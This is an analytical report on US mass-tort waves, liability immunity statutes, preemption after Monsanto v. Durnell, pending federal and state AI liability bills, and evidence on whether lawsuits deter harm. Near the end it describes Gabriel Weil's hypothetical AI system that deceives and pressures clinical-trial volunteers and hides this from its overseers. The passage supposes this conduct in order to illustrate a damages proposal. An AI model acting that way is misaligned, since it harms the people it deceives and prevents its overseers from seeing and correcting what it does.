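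In August 2002 lawyers sued McDonald's on behalf of New York teenagers who blamed its food for their obesity and related illnesses. The federal judge in *Pelman v. McDonald's* dismissed the case in January 2003. He reasoned that people already know that large amounts of fast food are unhealthy, and that the complaint did not separate the effect of McDonald's meals from everything else the teenagers ate and did. An appeals court revived the consumer-protection claims in 2005. In 2010 another judge refused to certify a class, because each member's weight had its own causes, and the plaintiffs dropped the case soon afterwards without a jury trial.

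The suit alarmed legislators more than it hurt McDonald's. The House of Representatives passed bills to ban obesity suits in 2004 and 2005. The Senate never passed one, but about half the states enacted their own bans.

The video game suits failed faster. In December 1997 a 14-year-old killed three students at a school in Paducah, Kentucky. The victims' parents sued game, film and website companies in 1999. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002) the Sixth Circuit ruled that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen that a player would commit murder. It also held that the ideas and images in a game are not a product under product liability law, and expressed concern about punishing protected speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court confirmed that the First Amendment protects video games.

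AI developers can cite all of this, but the argument that the harm was unforeseeable is weaker for them. A game publisher shows every player much the same images and learns nothing about their plans, whereas a chatbot user may describe a planned attack to the chatbot, and the developer may have software that looks for such messages.

Theories can also succeed for years before higher courts reject them. *Changes Are Coming* (2026), written by the lawyers Stegmaier and Alexander for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, gives medical monitoring as an example. In a 1984 case about orphans who had survived a plane crash, a federal appeals court allowed a claim for the cost of watching for future illness. Other courts extended the idea over the next 15 to 20 years, and the threat of almost unlimited damages led to several large settlements. Then a series of state supreme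 courts, including Michigan's in 2005 and Delaware's in 2023, required plaintiffs to show a present injury.

Public nuisance followed a similar path in the opioid wave. The MDL judge accepted the theory in 2018, and the Ohio Supreme Court rejected it for products in 2024, after most of the big companies had agreed to pay. Stegmaier and Alexander suggest that such rulings come late because trial judges are reluctant to dismiss a grieving parent's case on a technicality, and large legal questions often reach an appeals court only after a plaintiff has won. They expect liability to expand the same way for software, but they doubt that hurtful words from a chatbot are an injury in the traditional sense. A later correction might start with that question.

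### When Congress protected an industry

Congress has limited liability for four products that are often compared with AI.

| Product | Trigger | First suits | Statute | Years to statute | What plaintiffs can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant | None | 1957 | Before any suits | Claim against a capped fund |
| Childhood vaccines | Suits over the whooping cough vaccine | 1978 | 1986 | 8 | Claim from a federal fund, then bring limited suits |
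| Small aircraft | Rising claims over old planes | Late 1970s (rise in claims) | 1994 | About 15 | Sue over planes and parts less than 18 years old |
| Firearms | Suits by cities | 1998 | 2005 | 7 | Sue under six exceptions |

Each starting date in the table roughly marks the beginning of the surge in lawsuits that led to the statute. Some suits came earlier. Plaintiffs had sued polio vaccine makers since the 1950s, and people have long sued over plane crashes.

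Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear plant operators must carry private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, whoever was at fault, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about losses beyond that. In exchange for this limit on their liability, operators give up many of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims can claim without proving carelessness. Congress meant the 1957 act to last ten years, but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

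The Supreme Court later counted nine suits over the whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Manufacturers were leaving the market, and Congress, fearing shortages, passed an act in 1986 under which a special court compensates listed injuries without proof of fault. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the awards, which have totaled more than $5 billion. Families can reject an award and sue, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the act bars all design-defect claims. Manufacturing-defect claims and some warning claims survive.

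The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 is much narrower. It bars most suits over small planes more than 18 years old, with a separate 18-year period for each new part. The limit does not protect a manufacturer that hid a defect from the aviation regulator. Congress passed the act after small-plane production had collapsed, which the industry blamed on lawsuits.

Starting with New Orleans in October 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers over the cost of shootings, in suits modeled on the states' tobacco litigation. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act barred most suits over someone else's criminal misuse of a gun, including those already in court, and gave victims nothing in return. A plaintiff can still sue over a defective gun, a negligent sale or a knowing violation of a law on gun sales or marketing. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook school used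 that last exception and settled with Remington's insurers for $73 million in 2022. Mexico also tried to use it, but lost unanimously in the Supreme Court in 2025. A 2026 U.S. House bill would broaden the definition of barred suits to cover "any theory of liability".

An AI statute modeled on the firearms statute would mostly block suits by victims of crimes committed with an AI system, such as cyberattacks. It would do much less to block suicide claims, because suicide is generally not a crime.

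Congress intervened in the firearms and vaccine waves after seven and eight years, well below the median of 16.5 years that the eight famous waves took to reach a global settlement. But Congress often declines to help defendants. In 1998 the Senate let a tobacco bill die. The bill had grown out of a proposed $368.5 billion deal in which the companies had sought limits on future suits. In 2006 the Senate blocked a $140 billion fund that would have replaced asbestos litigation. Both industries had spent far longer in court than gun makers.

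### Monsanto v. Durnell

Existing federal law can also stop a wave. John Durnell blamed his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma on about 20 years of using Roundup, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the state court's judgment in *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* and sent the case back.

Hjelmaas explains, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, that the federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Earlier cases had established that a duty under state tort law counts as a requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not lawfully change the label without the agency's permission. Seven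 justices therefore held that a verdict for leaving out the warning imposed a requirement different from the federal one.

Durnell argued that Missouri and federal law imposed the same requirement, an adequate warning. The majority thought this too general because it ignored the EPA's specific decision about this label. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that the true federal requirement is the statute's continuing ban on misleading labels. Under the statute, registering a product is no defence to breaking that ban. In her view, an approved label can still be unlawful, and a state jury that finds it inadequate adds nothing to the federal requirement.

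The ruling came eleven years after the first Roundup suits and six years after Bayer's global settlement. Before the decision, experts told KCUR (2026) that a win for Bayer could significantly narrow its liability in tens of thousands of cases. Hjelmaas goes further and calls the ruling the end of the Roundup wave. That may be a little strong, because the Court held in 2005 that claims over a pesticide's design or manufacture do not impose labelling requirements. Some plaintiffs can therefore still bring such claims, though they have rarely relied on them.

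Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. The law firm Dechert reads it as a signal for other products with similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, treats it mainly as an application of one statute's wording. Under either reading, a company can block a plaintiff's claim only if Congress has written a preemption clause and a federal rule or decision conflicts with the claim.

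No federal agency currently approves a chatbot's warnings or design in the way the EPA approves a pesticide label. If Congress created such an agency and copied the clause in pesticide law that bars states from adding to or changing federal labeling requirements, developers could argue that approval shielded them from many state injury claims, even if the new statute never mentioned lawsuits. The wording of a future licensing law could therefore matter more to plaintiffs than a bill explicitly about liability.

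### The federal fight over state AI law

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, the first major attempt to displace them. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, says the plan would have preempted every state AI law except generally applicable ones, which cover everybody, as negligence law does, and put "essentially nothing" in place of the preempted laws.

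In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order like this can't displace state law by itself. Six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Biometric Update reports that the White House framework would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

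Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of the same trade, federal safety rules in exchange for fewer state ones. The table includes these proposals, along with bills aimed directly at liability.

| Proposal | Main effect | Effect on ordinary injury suits | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (June 2025) | Conditional immunity when professionals use AI | Would bar some | Not enacted |
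| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | New federal product liability claim | Would add to them | Not enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | State safe harbour for catastrophic harm | Would bar some | Separate from the safety law Illinois enacted |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Three-year preemption of state laws on model development | Probably little | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Federal safety rules replace similar state ones | Would keep nearly all | Not enacted |
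| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty of care, power to block models, preemption | Depends on final wording | Not enacted |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft but thought a version with narrower preemption would be an excellent first step.

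Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws that protect minors from AI.

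That exception should protect negligence and product liability suits, but developers could contest this. The ban covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). After *Durnell*, a developer could argue that a jury verdict against it for failing to disclose dangerous test results is such a requirement. The plaintiff would reply that the duty to warn applies to other products as much as to AI. The plaintiff has the better argument on this wording, but appeals could take years to settle the point.

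The bill does contain one true immunity, for the licensed auditors who would check the largest developers. A person injured in a catastrophe could sue an auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. Discovery could not begin until the auditor had a chance to seek dismissal. Developers would get no such protection. The auditors' reports to the government would also be exempt from public-records requests, so plaintiffs might have to reach discovery to see them.

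Less is public about the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to combine a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. If only a federal agency could enforce that duty, and the override covered tort claims, the bill would seriously threaten injury suits. If injured people could enforce the duty, they might be better off than they are now.

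The AI LEAD Act would help plaintiffs. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it to let people bring product liability claims in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill would largely settle the argument over whether software is a product. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise and a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. A violation of a safety law would count as a defect, but the plaintiff would still have to prove causation. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

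Two more senators signed on to the bill in March 2026, but as of June WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* listed no action on it beyond referral to committee. In October a House Democrat circulated a separate draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer from liability when a professional such as a doctor relies on its AI and an error harms a client. The developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limits, and would lose protection if it had been reckless. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for far larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI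 supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Neither bill would protect a developer from a typical suicide claim by a consumer's family.

Any federal bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but think a federal standard has become more likely. President Trump can still veto a bill, so broad immunity and a broad new right to sue both look unlikely before 2029 unless the parties trade one for the other.

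### The arguments over immunity

*America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for limiting liability. Its main complaint is that when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third puts it in an app, none of them can know in advance how a court will divide the blame. The essay argues that they may respond by holding back useful products, and that small firms will suffer most because they can't afford years of litigation. It credits Section 230 with the growth of the American internet industry. It also objects that the AI LEAD Act would hold developers to standards too vague to follow.

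Some of the essay's evidence is weak. It puts lawyers and overhead at 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of tort spending, but RAND's estimate for asbestos, an unusually wasteful wave, was 58 cents. Asbestos and tobacco are also odd examples of excessive litigation, since the companies hid the dangers for decades and the suits came too late to prevent most of the deaths. R Street itself accepts that developers should be liable when defective systems cause tangible injuries.

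Peter Huber made a more careful argument in the 1980s, in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*. He separated private risks, such as those of cars and wood stoves, from public risks, which come from mass production or large central facilities and are spread thinly over many people. Traditional tort law suited private risks because it required an identifiable victim and culprit. Huber thought courts handled public risks such as vaccines and nuclear plants badly. In a vaccine case, for example, the jury sees the injured child but not the thousands of people the vaccine protected.

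On that reasoning, the case for immunity is weakest for the suits now in court. A family's suit over one death, with a record of every message, is close to the traditional dispute that Huber thought courts could handle. An AI-assisted pandemic, by contrast, would be a public risk in his sense.

Opponents of immunity want stronger liability for that kind of disaster. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model state bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as the law already does for activities such as blasting. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design and training, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which supports the AI LEAD Act, adds that product liability makes companies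 consider safety while designing a product.

Secrecy is a good reason to shift the burden of proof, but a weaker argument for relying on courts alone. A regulator or auditor with access to a model can look for dangers before anyone is hurt, whereas discovery starts afterwards. The nuclear and vaccine statutes show that Congress can limit lawsuits and still compensate victims, because both provided a dedicated source of money and an easier standard of proof. SB 3444 would call for safety reports from developers but, unlike those statutes, would not create a fund for people they harmed.

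## Whether liability changes what companies do

People arguing over immunity assume that companies respond to the prospect of lawsuits. In the standard economic account, a company compares the cost of a precaution with the payments it would avoid. A payment that may never come, or is many years away, counts for less than the harm itself.

### How much a dollar of harm weighs

Let L be the harm a product will do, q the chance that the company will have to pay for it, T the number of years until it pays, and r the company's discount rate, meaning the annual return it expects on its money. The harm then enters the company's calculations as:

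W = q × L ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ

With q = 0.3, T = 8 and r = 10%, a dollar of harm counts for 0.3 ÷ 2.14, or about 14 cents. Investors in start-ups often expect much higher returns, and with r at 25% the same dollar counts for about 5 cents. The table keeps q at 0.3 and varies the delay.

| Years until payment | Weight at 10% | Weight at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 3 | 23 cents | 15 cents |
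| 8 | 14 cents | 5 cents |
| 16.5 | 6 cents | Under 1 cent |

The longest delay in the table is the median time from first suit to global settlement in the eight famous waves. It leaves out the years between the injury and the first suit, so the full delay from injury to settlement was often longer.

The imaginary humidifier maker could prevent $10 of expected harm per machine with a $4 filter. If it weighs that harm at 14 cents on the dollar, it expects the filter to save it only $1.40, so it leaves the filter out. Faster courts alone would not change that decision, because even immediate payment would raise the expected saving only to $3. A court could raise the saving to the full $10 by awarding about seven times the harm whenever a plaintiff won. This is one traditional argument for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation.

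The formula leaves out the company's own defence costs, which strengthen the deterrent. Delay also weakens deterrence less when investors can anticipate the liability. A company's share price can fall on the day a damaging document appears, and executives who own shares lose money immediately. But a manager who expects to leave within three years may ignore a settlement that is eight years away.

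### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. In 1986, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called this the judgment-proof problem. Once a company's expected debts exceed its assets, it has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a paper by Amir, Chriki and Omer for a 2024 workshop on AI and access to justice, applies the idea to start-ups that sell AI legal advice. Such a company can serve thousands of people at little cost, so one systematic error could cause far more damage than it could repay. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets gives 100,000 customers bad advice that costs each of them $5,000. The harm is $500 million, but the company can lose only a tenth of that. If it has a 30% chance of having to pay, would pay eight years later and discounts future losses at 25% a year, each dollar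 of harm counts for about half a cent in its decisions today.

Amir and colleagues propose insurance as the remedy. An insurer that charges more to companies with high error rates makes them pay for risk before anyone sues. Deductibles also help, because the company still bears part of each loss. A flat premium would weaken the incentive to be careful, because the company would pay the same however careless it was.

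Liability's effect on what companies do therefore depends largely on whether insurers can measure the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some scholars think insurers' influence over the companies they cover is often overstated, and that insurers usually cap what they will pay. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI claims altogether.

### Costs passed on to buyers

A company that can pay damages may recover the money from its customers through higher prices. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, use the example of a widget that costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average. If the maker has to pay for the harm, the price rises to $11. People who value the widget at less than $11 stop buying it, so harm falls even though the design has not changed.

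Litigation costs spoil this result. If the maker and the buyer each spend 40 cents per widget on lawyers, the widget effectively costs the buyer $11.80. Somebody who values it at $11.50 then won't buy it, even though it would be worth buying without the legal fees.

A company that passes its liability costs on to customers still has an incentive to make a safer product, because fewer claims would let it undercut its rivals. But people who use a chatbot without paying see no price that could reflect its risk, and the developer has to recover its liability costs from subscribers, advertisers or investors.

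### Companies that gained protection or faced new risks

Pat Akey and Ian Appel found an unusually good test of the judgment-proof problem in industrial pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's polluted site. Some regional appeals courts had already set similar limits, so the ruling changed the law mainly in the other regions. Akey and Appel compared the toxic emissions that plants in the two groups of regions must report to the federal government, before and after the ruling.

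*The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) estimates that the new protection from liability raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The increase seems to have come from lower spending on pollution control, since there was little sign that the plants were producing more. This is strong evidence that companies respond to liability, but this liability was for cleanup costs under a federal statute. Injury suits pose a less certain threat because they require proof that the pollution made someone ill.

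In *Growing Out of Trouble?* (2011), Todd Gormley and David Matsa studied companies that suddenly faced a risk of very large claims after learning they had been exposing workers to a carcinogen. Many, especially those with weak finances, responded by buying big, unrelated businesses with healthy cash flows. Their shares tended to fall when they announced the purchases, which suggests that the managers were protecting their own positions at the shareholders' expense. Fear of liability changed what these companies did, but the purchases did nothing for the exposed workers.

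### What happened when states limited lawsuits

Starting in the 1980s, many states passed laws to limit injury suits, usually called tort reform. If the threat of suits makes people careful, accidents should have risen in those states. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared states' rates of accidental death over time, excluding traffic deaths. They estimate that the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths between 1981 and 2000, a little over 2% of the roughly one million such deaths in the US in that period.

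Their explanation is that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people buy more of them. People who cannot easily sue may also take more care.

*Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), an earlier paper by the same authors, reached a different result, estimating that the reforms led to about 7,500 more road deaths. Some individual reforms also had opposite effects in the two studies.

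| Reform | Deaths outside traffic | Traffic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on product liability | Fewer | Fewer |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | Fewer | More |
| Subtracting the victim's insurance payments from damages | More | Fewer |

These reversals are hard to explain if liability has one general effect on how careful people are. The result for product liability is consistent, however, and is evidence against the idea that such suits save lives. States also chose when to pass reforms, so other changes in those states could explain part of any difference.

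Public Citizen, a consumer group, attacked an early draft of the first study as relying on "junk science" in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths Relies* (2005). The draft estimated that 14,222 lives had been saved. The published estimate was almost 70% higher, and that change is a better reason for caution than the group's rhetoric.

Research on medical malpractice suggests that liability does deter harm. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black studied states that capped damages for noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering. Certain non-fatal injuries to hospital patients became more common after the caps, as deterrence theory predicts.

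Caps may be a poor measure of liability, though. Sharkey (2005) examined malpractice verdicts from 1992, 1996 and 2001 in counties across 22 states and found that caps had no significant effect on total compensatory awards. One explanation is that lawyers and juries shifted money from pain and suffering to economic losses, which the caps did not limit. Caps could still discourage people from suing or lower settlements, but verdicts would not show either effect.

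### The debate over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell used their widget example in a broader argument that product liability probably costs more than it is worth for many widely sold products. Law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal, describing this as a case against all liability for widely sold products, including liability for carelessness. Polinsky and Shavell objected that they had never proposed abolishing liability for every such product.

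They argue first that customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous and pay more for safety features they understand. Carmakers were installing electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, before regulators required it. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, answer that customers often learn of dangers too late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them.

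Polinsky and Shavell's argument also relies on regulation. Federal agencies already set safety standards for cars, aircraft and medicines, and they watch widely sold products more closely than obscure ones. Goldberg and Zipursky think this gives the agencies too much credit, because regulators depend on companies for information and often lack money or political support. Polinsky and Shavell had acknowledged those weaknesses but still thought liability added little to what markets and regulators achieved together.

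They support that claim with studies of three products:

- Small aircraft: manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for decades, and it fell more slowly after liability increased.
- Cars: John Graham compared deaths with the growth of liability between 1950 and 1988 and found no significant effect.
- Whooping cough vaccine: Richard Manning found that the vaccine was no safer after the surge in suits of the 1980s than before it.

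Goldberg and Zipursky reply that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. A plane that cannot stay in the air is useless as well as dangerous, so its maker would try to prevent crashes even without lawsuits. Biology and regulation leave a vaccine maker few alternative designs. They also point out that Graham measured liability by counting reported cases in a legal database, a very rough method.

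Their most important objection is that the studies test only whether more liability made products safer than some liability did. Manufacturers were already liable for negligence before strict product liability spread in the 1960s and 1970s, and no study compares either system with one in which injured customers cannot sue at all. If the threat of negligence suits had already produced the cheapest improvements, a large rise in litigation might have had little further effect.

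This is a good reason not to abolish product liability, but it doesn't show that liability makes products safer. Polinsky and Shavell note in their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study showing that product liability reduced accidents. The best evidence on the other side is a set of interviews that George Eads and Peter Reuter published in 1983. Executives of large companies told them that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave no clear direction about what to change. Polinsky and Shavell set such evidence aside because it doesn't measure accidents.

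The two pairs of authors also disagree about compensation. Polinsky and Shavell argue that most victims already have some insurance, so a court award adds less than its size suggests. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a man with $100,000 in financial losses, $70,000 of them uninsured, who settles for $60,000. After his lawyer and insurer take their shares, he keeps $30,000. That is $40,000 less than his uninsured losses, but it could still matter a great deal to him.

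On costs, Polinsky and Shavell have the stronger case. They estimate that the product liability system spends about a dollar on legal and administrative expenses for every dollar a victim receives. Goldberg and Zipursky admit that product liability is expensive, but do not weigh that expense against the benefits. They give more importance to the principle that a person injured by a company's wrongdoing should be able to hold the company to account. A reader who accepts this principle can support liability even if its effect on safety is small.

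Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports liability for AI more strongly than their conclusion about cars and medicines might suggest. They expect liability to add little where markets and regulation are strong. Chatbots attract plenty of press attention, but no federal agency sets detailed safety standards for them as agencies do for cars and aircraft. They also think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, because strangers cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. That argument applies to the victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model, but not to a teenager harmed by her own conversations with a chatbot, because she is a customer.

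### When liability drove out useful products

Liability helped make small aircraft scarce, whether or not it made them safer. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small planes in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. Recession and other costs also contributed to the decline, but Cessna resumed making small piston-engine planes after Congress limited liability for old aircraft in 1994. In a 2008 study that Polinsky and Shavell cite, Randy Nelson and James Drews found that strict liability had raised the accident rate, because it reduced sales of new planes and left people flying older, more dangerous ones.

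The 1994 act also allowed a direct test of how owners respond, because a plane does not change on the day it passes the act's 18-year limit. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age. Owners and pilots apparently took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. This result may not apply to products whose users have little control over the danger.

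The vaccine suits threatened supply more seriously. By late 1984 only one commercial manufacturer was still distributing the whooping cough vaccine in the United States. A version with fewer side effects reached American infants in 1996, ten years after Congress moved most claims out of the ordinary courts. Publicity from the suits may have encouraged the research behind it, but the threat of damages did not produce a safer vaccine when that threat was greatest.

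Medical implants provide the clearest evidence that liability can reduce innovation. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon, and the implants' manufacturer had gone bankrupt. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

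Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). After legal risk rose for suppliers of implant materials, implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other devices. Patents for the materials did not fall significantly, so the suppliers' customers bore the damage. Congress protected most of these suppliers from product liability suits over implants in 1998.

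AI has a similar supply chain. A company that earns very little from a hospital's use of its model might withdraw the model after one expensive lawsuit, even if the hospital's product saves lives. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* makes a related point about new products, which may be safer overall but carry unfamiliar risks. If courts are harder on unfamiliar risks than on familiar ones, liability will discourage some products that would have reduced injuries. The R Street Institute essay raises the same concern about driverless cars, which could save many lives even if they are imperfect.

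These cases don't show that suppliers and manufacturers should always have immunity. The implant suppliers had little control over the finished design, while an AI developer decides how to train its model and what safeguards to build in. The developer is closer to the implant maker than to DuPont when the fault lies in the model itself.

### Cigarettes after the 1998 settlement

The tobacco companies that settled with the states in 1998 passed much of the cost to smokers almost immediately. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack that November, or about 21%. Their yearly payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes they sell, so the settlement works much like a tax on each pack.

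Higher prices reduce smoking, but it is hard to say by how much in this case because smoking was already declining. Earlier research implied that a price rise of this size would cut smoking during pregnancy by 7% to 21%. In a 2006 paper, Douglas Levy and Ellen Meara studied 9.6 million American births between January 1996 and February 2000 and reported that, after allowing for the existing trend, smoking during pregnancy fell much less than predicted.

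The settlement also banned billboards and cartoon characters in cigarette advertising, but the companies shifted their spending to other kinds of promotion. According to the Federal Trade Commission, they spent $6.7 billion on advertising and promotion in 1998 and $15.2 billion in 2003, much of it on discounts that partly offset the price increase.

Another part of the deal worked better. The companies had to pay for a new foundation, which ran an anti-smoking campaign for teenagers called "truth". Smoking among students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18% in 2002. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared areas where teenagers saw the advertisements often with areas where they saw them less, and credited the campaign with about 22% of the drop, or 1.6 percentage points.

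None of this made cigarettes safer. The settlement reduced smoking by making cigarettes dearer and by paying someone else to argue against them.

### Money, documents, orders and regulation

Lawsuits might change a company's conduct in several ways, and the statistical evidence is strongest for their financial cost. Akey and Appel found that companies did less to control pollution when they expected to pay less for it, and the tobacco companies raised prices as soon as they owed the states money. But a company can also respond to expensive claims by dropping a useful product or buying an unrelated business. The evidence that these costs change decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make products safer.

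The best case studies suggest that companies improve safety mainly because of publicity and regulators. Graham also examined five disputes over vehicle safety, including one over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. He concluded that manufacturers had mainly feared for their reputations or responded to regulators. He found that liability was never necessary for an improvement, but that it contributed to most of them and sometimes made them happen sooner. Both sides of the product liability debate cite these findings, with Polinsky and Shavell stressing that liability wasn't necessary and Goldberg and Zipursky that it contributed.

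Lawsuits contribute to both publicity and regulation. Discovery brought out many of the documents that damaged the asbestos, tobacco and Dalkon Shield companies, which regulators and reporters might never have obtained. But lawyers can keep what they find to themselves. In 2001 The New York Times reported that some plaintiffs' lawyers had known of a pattern of Firestone tyre failures since 1996 and had not told the federal safety agency. They feared that their cases would suffer if an investigation found no defect. About 190 people died in crashes linked to the tyres in the four years after 1996.

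The prospect of disclosure can also make a company less careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that an AI developer might avoid investigating a danger or writing down what it finds because a plaintiff could later use the record to prove negligence. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring developers to test for certain dangers and keep the results.

Court orders and settlement terms provide the clearest evidence that lawsuits change what companies do. Meta's settlement requires its new limits on teenagers' use, so the lawsuits clearly caused them. It remains uncertain whether such terms reduce harm. Tobacco promotion grew after the 1998 settlement, which shows how easily a company can shift its effort to something the terms allow.

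Regulation can save many lives. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study of crashes in the late 1970s which estimated that new car standards had saved up to 9,200 lives. It is much harder to show that lawsuits produced a regulation. After the Firestone deaths became public in 2000, Congress required car and tyre makers to report injury claims to the safety agency, so that regulators would learn of the next pattern of injuries sooner. Lawsuits had uncovered the Firestone pattern, but Congress acted only after press coverage and a recall. In other waves of lawsuits, including those over vaccines and firearms, Congress responded by restricting the lawsuits.

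### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

All these studies concern harms that a company could at least partly pay for. An AI system that helped someone cause a pandemic could do far more damage than its developer is worth. In an essay in Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of a system that kills a million people. American agencies value a life saved by regulation at more than $13 million, so the harm would exceed $13 trillion. If a fraction of those deaths would bankrupt the company, it would have no further financial reason to prevent the rest. The company would pay nothing if the catastrophe destroyed the courts.

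Compensation alone therefore cannot deter a disaster of this size. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages when their systems cause smaller harms that could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

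Suppose the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have done $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would let each participant collect $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so the company pays for the risk as well as the injuries.

Current law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. In a summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that no court has based punitive damages on a disaster that never happened. State courts could change their own rules on malice, but he thinks legislation is more likely to work, partly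 because developers would know the rules before the first case.

Weil also wants strict liability for some AI harms. A plaintiff suing for negligence must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and courts don't count refusing to build the system as a precaution. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still create a serious danger. Strict liability would give it a reason to look for better practices. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that this would discourage valuable innovation. Weil replies that it is better for the government to subsidise useful research directly than to let developers impose their risks on other people.

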